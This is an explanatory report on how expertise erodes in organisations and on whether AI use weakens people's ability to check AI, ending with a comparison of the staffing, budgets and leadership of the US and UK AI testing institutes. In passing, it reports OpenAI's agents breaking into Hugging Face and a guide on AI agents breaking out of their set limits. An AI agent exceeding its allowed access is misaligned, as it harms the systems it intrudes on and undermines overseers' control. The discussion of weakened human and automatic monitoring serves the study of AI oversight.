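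### Forgetting at an aircraft factory

Organisations can also lose skills by not using them. Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. Its workers became much faster at first, and the 112th plane took 226,000 hours of labour, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours per plane rose again, although Lockheed still had its factory and designs.

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* attributes much of this rise to organisational forgetting, in which a company's stock of experience shrinks unless it keeps producing. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Manufacturers lay people off when orders fall, and often cannot rehire the same workers when orders return. A union agreement made this worse by letting senior workers take vacant jobs or displace junior colleagues. One opening could change who did as many as ten jobs, so an organisation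 can lose experience even if its workers forget nothing.

Benkard's equation for experience is

E_t = δ × E_(t−1) + q_(t−1)

Here E is experience in a given month, q is the number of planes finished in the month before, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Benkard estimates δ at 0.96, so 61 per cent of experience survives a year. Each doubling of experience reduces the labour needed for a plane by 35 to 40 per cent.

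Suppose a factory has built 42 planes a year for a long time and then slows to four. According to the equation, after a year its experience has fallen by 35 per cent and each plane takes about a third more labour. Changing the product also makes some experience less useful. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011, only about 70 per cent of production tasks overlapped with those for the existing models.

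Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that such estimates are too high. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, which built the MD-80 airliner. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, explains that their model includes strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for spare parts from unfinished planes. The model closely tracks the MD-80's costs without assuming any organisational forgetting, and it also attributes less to forgetting at Lockheed.

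Kleiner and colleagues also found that production costs rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal, which they attribute to supervisors staying and taking over work on the production line. This is weaker evidence against Benkard than it seems. In his equation, three months without production would reduce experience by about 12 per cent and raise labour per plane by 8 or 9 per cent, which might also look slight. Strikers also come back, unlike many laid-off workers. The findings on parts shortages are stronger evidence against him, although Kleiner and colleagues lacked data on Lockheed's shortages and had to use a substitute.

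The dispute is mainly about how fast organisations forget, so the 61 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for an AI regulator. But a regulator could forget in the same way if its work came in bursts. Suppose an AI company stopped giving a testing institute access to its models for a year. Some evaluators would leave, others would move to different projects, and the institute would have to retrain people when access resumed. Practising on publicly available models in the meantime would preserve some of the skill. The strike evidence suggests that keeping managers who can do the testing themselves would also help.

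### When a firm removes its software

Skills can fade even when the same people stay in the same jobs and the work never stops. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes an accounting firm that relied on software to handle fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, whose falling value accountants must record each year. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found they had lost much of the skill needed to do the work themselves.

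*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on such a firm, explains why nobody had noticed the accountants losing their skills. The accountants trusted the software and paid less attention to what it was doing, and managers saw no reason to make them practise. As their skills declined, the accountants became less able to judge the software's results, so they relied on it even more.

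Technology caused this loss, unlike those in Germany and at USDA, which came from dismissals and departures. But the loss was gradual, and the sudden event was the removal of the technology. An AI company could face the same surprise if it found its automatic monitor unreliable and had to switch it off. By then, its staff might have spent years reading the monitor's summaries and seldom examined an AI agent's actions from start to finish.

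Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that removing an AI system does not restore the human ability it displaced. There is still little evidence for this. Frimpong's main business example is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women, and no independent account shows how the tool affected recruiters' later judgement.

An accounting firm can also recover lost skills in ways that AI overseers might not be able to. Accountants have worked on fixed assets for generations, so a firm can buy a textbook, send people on a course or hire someone who has always done the work by hand. AI oversight is too new to have many such people. If most evaluators learned the job with the same automatic tools, an agency could not easily find one who had learned without them.

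### When new technology makes old skills useless

A technological leap can make experts' skills irrelevant even if the experts still have them. In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson call a change competence-enhancing if it builds on what existing firms know, and competence-destroying if firms need new skills and knowledge to use it.

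Tushman and Anderson studied the American cement, airline and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980. In each, long periods of small improvements alternated with rare leaps:

| Industry | Leap | Effect on existing firms' competence |
|---|---|---|
| Cement | Rotary kilns burning powdered coal, 1890s | Destroyed it |
| Cement | Much longer kilns, 1900s | Enhanced it |
| Airlines | The DC-3, 1930s; jets, 1950s; wide-body jets, 1960s | Enhanced it |
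| Minicomputers | Integrated circuits, 1960s | Destroyed it |
| Minicomputers | Semiconductor memory, 1970s | Enhanced it |

The size of a technological leap did not determine whether existing firms' knowledge kept its value. An airline that bought jets still needed to know how to plan routes, train crews and sell tickets, whereas a cement maker that knew how to run an upright kiln had to learn a different process when rotary kilns arrived.

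New firms usually introduced the competence-destroying changes, after which more companies entered the industry and market shares shifted. Industries became more stable after competence-enhancing changes, which usually came from existing firms. Industry analysts' predictions became less accurate after both kinds of change. The first firms to adopt a new technology tended to grow faster than the rest.

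Only two of the leaps in the table destroyed competence, so the general pattern is based on few examples. Tushman and Anderson also classified the changes in hindsight and tracked how firms fared, not the abilities of the people in them. Still, of these studies, only theirs examines trouble caused by a sudden technological change.

A cement maker whose skills become obsolete can lose its customers to a competitor, but a regulator in the same position keeps its legal powers and may go on running tests that no longer reveal much. Companies that understood the new systems could then bypass the regulator even if none of its staff had resigned.

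A change can also destroy competence in one organisation but not in another. An AI company that invents a new kind of model learns how it works while developing it, whereas outside evaluators start from the finished product. The same advance could therefore build on the developer's skills and make the evaluators' useless.

Some oversight skills are more vulnerable to a technological shock than others. If companies replaced today's language models with systems that worked on quite different principles, researchers who specialise in the internal workings of language models might have to start again. People who test whether a system will help to make a weapon could keep many of their methods, because they look at what the system does. Statisticians, investigators and lawyers would lose even less of their expertise.

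Keeping experts to prevent depletion could make obsolescence worse. Waldinger's results suggest that organisations should do almost anything to keep their best people, because those people attract their own successors. But if a leap in AI made their knowledge obsolete, they might defend familiar methods and recruit others who shared them. An agency facing fast AI progress would need to keep its leading experts and give them time to learn how the new systems work.

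## Studies of whether AI use weakens the skill to check AI

The accountants in the previous section lost skills without changing jobs, because software did the work that had kept them in practice. A psychologist at University College London described this problem in the 1980s, when computers were taking over the routine running of factories, power stations and aircraft. Researchers have recently begun to test whether AI has the same effect on doctors, programmers and students who use it.

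### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves a plant's operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Taking over requires practice, which automation removes, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than normal. The first automated plants could rely on people who had learned by running plants by hand, but later operators would lack that experience.

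Watching an automated system is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm helps, but someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Keeping a log does not solve the problem, because operators can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, nobody can check each decision as it happens, and the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

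Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely intervene. She based this on earlier studies of industrial operators and did not estimate how fast skills fade.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. It compared only examinations in which the doctors did not use AI.

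In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

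The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed in those months could explain the fall. For example, doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced.

Those totals also imply that the doctors used AI in about 730 of the later examinations. If they tended to use it on patients more likely to have adenomas, those examined without it would have had fewer to find. The HMP Global Learning Network reports that the fall persisted after Budzyń and colleagues accounted for patients' age and sex. But the doctors may have known other things about their patients' risk.

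A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Given the sample size, the result is compatible with a change ranging from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

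The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while using AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, but the gain over their original rate disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so the study provides little evidence about what beginners retained.

Both studies could be right. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI completely, and the experienced ones then did an average of 174 examinations each without it. A brief dip in performance at the start would hardly show in their overall results. The Polish doctors kept switching between examinations with AI and without it. They may have kept their skill but become less attentive when the AI was off.

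Neither study tested whether doctors could catch the AI's mistakes. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when an AI system fails and detecting its errors while it runs. Finding polyps unaided is closer to taking over. Most AI overseers spend far more time looking for errors than taking over.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Randomised trials provide stronger evidence about how AI affects learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write complete solutions on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

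The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, which the paper gives as 17 per cent. *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the trial, reports that the AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI did help the slowest workers, since everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

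Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
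| Began with questions, then handed the work to AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Two of these groups relied on AI to write their code, but the group whose members then asked the assistant to help them understand the code scored more than twice as high as the other. However, the groups were tiny and people chose their own methods, so those who asked more questions may have been more eager to learn.

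Even programmers with at least seven years' experience scored lower on average when they had AI, because the library was new to them too. Experienced evaluators who had to start again after a leap in AI could also learn the new system badly, especially if pressured to let existing AI tools do the testing.

Coding agents, which edit a program directly, had a similar effect on students. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 students to build a small web game. Some used an agent, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users finished faster and with more accurate code, but understood their own code much less well. Among the agent users, novices submitted code as accurate as that of stronger programmers but did worse on questions about it.

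People can perform worse on their own after using AI for a few minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people, in which some participants had an AI assistant that was then removed without warning. In the better-controlled of the two experiments on fractions, people who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had not. Among the AI users, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Missed practice and reduced effort are likelier causes than forgetting, since hardly anyone forgets how to add fractions in ten minutes.

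Some programmers believe that AI has taught them new skills. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 37 per cent described doing work that had been beyond them. They also wrote down some of their tacit knowledge as instructions for AI, which could help an organisation keep that knowledge when people leave. The survey did not test what the developers had learned, so it does not show whether they could check the new kinds of work they produced with AI.

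### Why confidence is a poor measure

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness. It reports a survey of students and staff at a German university, conducted in three waves over six months. The share who felt able to solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0 to 72.7 per cent. The share who felt able to check answers to such problems rose from 85.7 to 91.4 per cent, then fell to 68.1 per cent. Daily AI use meanwhile grew from 52 to 96 per cent.

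The main fall is 17 percentage points, from about 18 people out of 20 to 16 out of 22. With samples this small, the margin of error on the difference is larger, at about 23 points. The waves also included different people. They had 21, 36 and 23 participants, so at least 15 people in the second wave had not been in the first, and at least 13 dropped out before the third. Students made up 43 per cent of the first wave and 61 per cent of the last. Without a comparison group that avoided AI, nobody can tell how much of the change AI caused.

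Even a large and reliable fall in confidence would not prove that people had become less skilled. They might have grown more realistic about their abilities, or started comparing themselves with a machine. More doubt would have been justified on the hardest problem in the third wave, where about 94 per cent of respondents thought the answer was correct but only 48 per cent of answers were.

Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well people check AI's work. They suggest giving people AI solutions with deliberate errors, much as Apollo Research did with automatic monitors. Such a test could compare heavy and light users of AI by counting the errors they caught and the correct work they wrongly rejected.

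### Evidence closer to checking

Some of the quiz questions in the programming trials come close to such a test. Shen and Tamkin's quiz asked people to find and diagnose errors, and the AI group trailed the group without AI by the most on these questions. A likely reason is that people without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them themselves. But the gap was smallest for reading code, which reviewers also need to do. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall score.

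Balepur and colleagues found that agent users did clearly worse on three of the four types of question about their own code, but not when asked how the website would change if someone altered a piece of it. That type may be the most like spotting the consequences of a fault. Together, the two trials suggest that AI users get less practice at finding faults, but they do not show that every part of checking suffers.

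People checking AI may also fail to use skills they still have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which an AI agent asks permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. The paper cites research on experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed automated tests. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making up their own minds.

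Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approvals could teach future models that bad work is acceptable, because companies train AI on people's feedback. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from users' own accounts. Balepur and colleagues found that students who automatically accepted an agent's edits understood their code less well, but the students may have accepted the edits because they did not understand them.

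AI can also improve detection, as it did for the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they used it. A testing institute could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return for better results, provided it could reliably tell when the tool was failing.

### How quickly skills and attention fail

Over-reliance can begin on the first day, while a person's skills are still intact. A sudden improvement in AI could make it worse by leaving reviewers with fewer errors to find. If a reviewer checks 200 outputs a day and the AI's error rate drops from one in 20 to one in 2,000, the reviewer goes from seeing ten errors a day to seeing one every ten days. If Bainbridge was right about attention, the reviewer would become more likely to miss the errors that remain. Those errors might also matter more if people had begun to trust the system with riskier work.

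Tests can detect a failure to learn within an hour, but an institution may not suffer from it for years. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week experiment in which undergraduates who relied more on AI learned less about a programming tool. It points out that a junior developer who learned poorly in 2025 would not be expected to do senior design work until 2030 to 2035. Any resulting lack of skill would add to the shortage of experts that economists predict when firms hire fewer beginners.

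The evidence is least consistent on whether experts lose skills they already have. The Polish doctors' skills may have declined within three months, while the Norwegians showed no lasting change. The accountants' skills eroded over a much longer period in which software did nearly all the relevant work. Skill loss probably depends more on how much unaided work people still do than on how long they have had AI.

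In a shock lasting only a few months, the most immediate danger is therefore over-reliance, followed by a failure to learn how the new systems work. Lost skills would matter most if overseers had depended on AI for years before the shock and then suddenly had to manage without it.

### From individuals to institutions

All the trials tested individuals, but an institution does not need every employee to have every skill. Gaube and colleagues describe layers of oversight in which some people correct individual outputs, others look for patterns across many outputs and redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce the rules. An institution can also rotate people between reviewing and hands-on testing, require them to practise, or employ specialists who work without AI. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* and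 concluded that an organisation is partly responsible for keeping its workforce capable and should match the authority it gives AI to its ability to supervise AI.

Adding reviewers can compensate for weaker individuals, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 errors out of 100. Two reviewers working independently would both miss only nine. If they use the same AI tool, and it causes all its users to miss the same 20 errors, each reviewer might still miss 30, but both would miss about 21. A third reviewer using the tool would find only about one more. An agency whose staff all depend on one tool can therefore catch far fewer errors than the same number of independent reviewers would.

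Managers may also overlook the decline, because AI can make a novice's work look like an expert's, as it did for Balepur's students. Rules that require practice without AI may be hard to enforce. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and a stricter warning reduced this only to about 25 per cent. The participants were paid online workers. Government evaluators would have more to lose by breaking such a rule, but they would face a similar temptation near a deadline.

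Institutions can also adopt AI before they decide how staff should use it. One manager told Bosch and colleagues that 94 per cent of staff at a national government ministry used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies. Such an agency may have no record of how well its staff could check work before they relied on AI, so any later decline would be hard to detect.

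## The staff, money and leadership of government AI overseers

Keeping reviewers in practice and employing specialists who work without AI both cost money. Governments differ widely in how much they spend on the bodies that test frontier AI and how long those bodies keep their leaders. The United States and Britain each announced a testing institute in November 2023. Both have since dealt with the same companies and models, so comparing them helps separate the effects of technology from those of politics.

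### Two institutes, three years on

Both institutes have changed their names. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become CAISSI, after President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The British body is now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

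AISI has far more money than the US centre. A Bloomberg column in Mint puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year and the US centre's at $10 million. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts AISI's budget at about eight times the US centre's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times.

Most of the disagreement comes from whether a loan is counted. Transformer, a news site about AI, counts about $15 million for the US centre this year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times the US figure with the loan and 8.8 times the figure without it. A slightly weaker pound or some rounding would bring 8.8 down to eight. The higher ratio is the better guide to lasting support,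 because the loan will run out. Mint also mentions £240 million that the British government awarded AISI in 2025. That cannot be an annual budget, because it would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Transformer, its total staff is more than three times the US centre's. It has almost six times the money, so it can spend up to about twice as much per employee. The US centre is small but has able staff. Its head of AI safety in July was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

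Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The web page of the AI centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers. AISI also relies on companies' goodwill.

| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK institute (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10m, or about $15m with the loan | About £66m |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 in technical jobs alone |
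| Power to compel companies | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Leader in 2026 | Two directors left, then an acting head | Interim director appointed in September 2025 |
| Findings in OpenAI's and Anthropic's mid-2026 model reports | None | Several vulnerabilities |

The last row comes from the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. It suggests that British testers found more flaws than the US centre did, or at least that more of their findings were published. The US centre was also testing models at the time and may have reported flaws privately.

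The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. That total includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also promotes AI research and industry, so the figure isn't comparable with AISI's count of technical staff. Companies can stop cooperating with AISI, but under the AI Act the Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It can also fine providers, including those that refuse to answer, up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

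### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. He then left, and accounts of his exit differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Burns as still going through onboarding and reports that a department official told the Daily Signal the department had decided "to move in a different direction". MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House forced him out after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted unrestricted use of the company's technology.

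Burns's successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports a department official as saying that everyone had understood the appointment as temporary from the start. The department's April statement had called him simply "the next Director". NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while looking for a permanent one.

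A temporary leader does not have to weaken an institute. AISI's interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. In AISI's case, though, the change in leadership did not result from a political quarrel with one of the companies it tests.

### What the US centre stopped publishing

In June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The pause was meant to last while they carried out an executive order Trump had signed on 2 June, and the centre kept testing models internally. White House officials had already made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

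The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to measure advanced models' hacking abilities in a classified process. Some officials complained that the centre was already doing this work. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish its research where possible, because companies and outside researchers build on it (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

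The centre still publishes some work. Its website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. In October it helped write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which advises companies on what to do when AI agents break out of the limits set for them. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", roughly how much AI improves what people can do.

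The public has mainly lost independent assessments of American models, such as the tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that the US and British institutes jointly published in late 2024. A hospital or a legislator cannot learn from a guide to good testing whether a particular American model is dangerous.

The system that replaced these assessments is hard to examine. Companies can volunteer their models for government testing up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. By August the White House had finished a framework for this testing but had not revealed its contents. In November the administration declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the framework, despite an earlier agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's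 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model hacks a power grid could help an attacker. But legislators cannot tell from outside whether the classified testers are more capable than the centre.

### Influence and independence

In the autumn the centre moved closer to the White House. Associated Press reported that the administration had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. Under the plan Reuters described in October, three senior officials would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

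Supporters of the move can argue that the centre had little influence where it was. Days before the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June, the centre's staff appear to have tested the model, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer concludes that the tests had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the White House also left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software flaws. Testers who work beside the decision-makers might at least be heard. Some people also hope that the president's attention will bring more money.

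Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the AI industry. Trump has called fears about AI a hoax, according to Mint, so a scientist who reported to his staff might hesitate to bring them alarming results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice says that treating model safety as a national security issue encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

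British experience suggests that limits on publishing are a bigger problem than closeness to political leaders. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and companies still publish the flaws that her institute finds. The US centre gained access to the White House after losing much of its freedom to publish, so outsiders are less likely to find out if officials ignore or alter its advice.

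Influence that depends on particular officials can also disappear when they leave. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, had left by June and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, while Cairncross was clashing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). By late November, Trump had nominated someone else to run Cairncross's office. The centre's staff may have to win the support of new superiors every few months.

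### Cuts at CISA

The June order shifted work to CISA, which defends federal computer networks and helps protect infrastructure, soon after the administration had cut the agency's workforce. About 1,000 people, nearly a third of the staff, left in the first months of Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Around 600 of them took a second buyout offer. An internal memo recorded that virtually all senior officials had left.

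The government is now trying to replace some of the staff it lost. In November the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The agency was still almost 1,000 employees below its January 2025 level, according to testimony at a congressional hearing that month. If that shortfall was measured after the 200 joined, hiring another 400 would leave CISA roughly 600 employees below its old size.

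Rebuilding the workforce has been slower than cutting it. In June the homeland security secretary estimated that hiring 600 people could take a year, and by September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance. Representative James Walkinshaw warned that former staff would be reluctant to return after officials had publicly criticised the agency and pushed people out, a problem that money alone would not solve.

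These figures cover all of CISA's employees, so they overstate the loss of technical experts, few of whom would have worked on frontier AI. But software engineers and security specialists have left other parts of the government too. In March 2025, for example, the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team that built software for federal agencies. A newer programme, the US Tech Force, has since hired nearly 500 engineers for the whole government, about half as many people as CISA alone lost.

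### Why experts gather in companies

Experts were moving to industry long before these cuts. Stanford University's AI Index (2024) reports that industry hired about 41 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2011 and about 71 per cent in 2022, while the universities' share fell from about 42 per cent to 20 per cent. Most of this shift came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a sudden leap in AI did not start it.

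Pay is the most obvious reason. The standard US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while AI companies offer higher salaries and shares that could make an employee rich. Britain has exempted AISI from the usual civil service pay limits. Many AISI staff still took a pay cut to join, which suggests AISI doesn't have to match companies' pay if the work is interesting and the gap is not too large.

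Experts also go where they can get computing power. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas calls the result a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to AI chips and models can do the research that would hold companies to account. He was speaking on a panel covered by Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). He cited the inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote a 91-page report on it without pay, using $400,000 worth of model access from OpenAI.

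That sum is 4 per cent of the US centre's annual appropriation, so buying as much computing power for each of 25 investigations would use up the appropriation and leave nothing for salaries. Companies can donate computing power, as OpenAI did, but investigators then depend on the company they are investigating.

Testing agents is also more work than testing chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, the critic of fast-takeoff predictions discussed earlier, told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still do something harmful along the way, so evaluators now have to examine every step.

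Access to unreleased models gives company researchers an advantage that governments cannot buy. A researcher who helps to train a model may work with it for months, watching it fail and learning what changes its behaviour, and this knowledge is mostly tacit. Under the June order, government testers get access to the model at most 30 days before other partners do. Frazier says that METR and Redwood did not get all the relevant files even after a serious incident, which left basic questions unanswered, including how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems.

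A government can acquire this knowledge by hiring from companies. This carries some risk, because former employees may feel loyal to old colleagues or hope to return to a well-paid job. AISI requires its staff to sign strict non-disclosure agreements. But a government that rules out people from a company it dislikes, as the White House reportedly did with Burns, excludes some of the few candidates who have worked on frontier models.

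### What Congress knows about AI

Legislators face a similar shortage. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes congressional staff whose bosses want to "do something on AI" but have given them no other instructions. Samuel Hammond says that technical talent is scarce in Congress, especially among Republicans. The workload is also growing for state legislators, who have introduced 1,346 bills about AI across 48 states in 2026.

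AI companies readily explain the technology to legislators. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. The Google and Meta totals include lobbying on other subjects, but Meta's lobbying cost more than twice what Congress gives the US centre. A company briefing can be accurate and still leave out whatever would support stricter rules, and a legislator without independent advice may not notice the omission.

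Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on technology. The office produced about 750 reports over 23 years, and a board of 12 legislators, balanced between the parties, approved its studies. Congress abolished the OTA in 1995 during a Republican drive for smaller government. At the time, the office cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money.

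Part of this capacity has come back. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the OTA. Germany kept its equivalent of the OTA, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch. Germany was one of the first countries to publish such a study, which suggests that an existing office can respond to a new technology much faster than a legislature can set up a new office.

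Fellowships bring some outside knowledge into government. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in new technologies in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Hammond works, trains mid-career conservative staff. These programmes can act within months, and some fellows may stay in government.

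Some critics say the fellowships have too many links to the technology industry. A fellow funded by the industry could give good advice on how models work but be less willing to question the industry's interests. Kosar thinks the programmes do more good than harm, but asks why Congress relies on private money for experts it has the power to hire directly. His explanation is that many voters already think Congress has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

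### Politics, budgets and technology

Most of the US losses were not caused by a leap in AI. Congress closed the OTA 27 years before ChatGPT. CISA's staff losses came from a cost-cutting drive. By most accounts, Burns lost his job because of a quarrel over Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon. A House rule on spending limits stopped legislators from raising the US centre's funding above $20 million this summer. NIST also had widespread leadership gaps before 2026. Slides that NIST (2025) presented in June of that year show acting heads in at least six posts, including chief counsel, chief financial officer and director of the communications laboratory. Most of these posts have little to do with frontier AI.

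Britain's AISI gained money and staff during the same advances in AI, and partly because of them. This also suggests that fast AI progress does not by itself drain testing institutes of experts.

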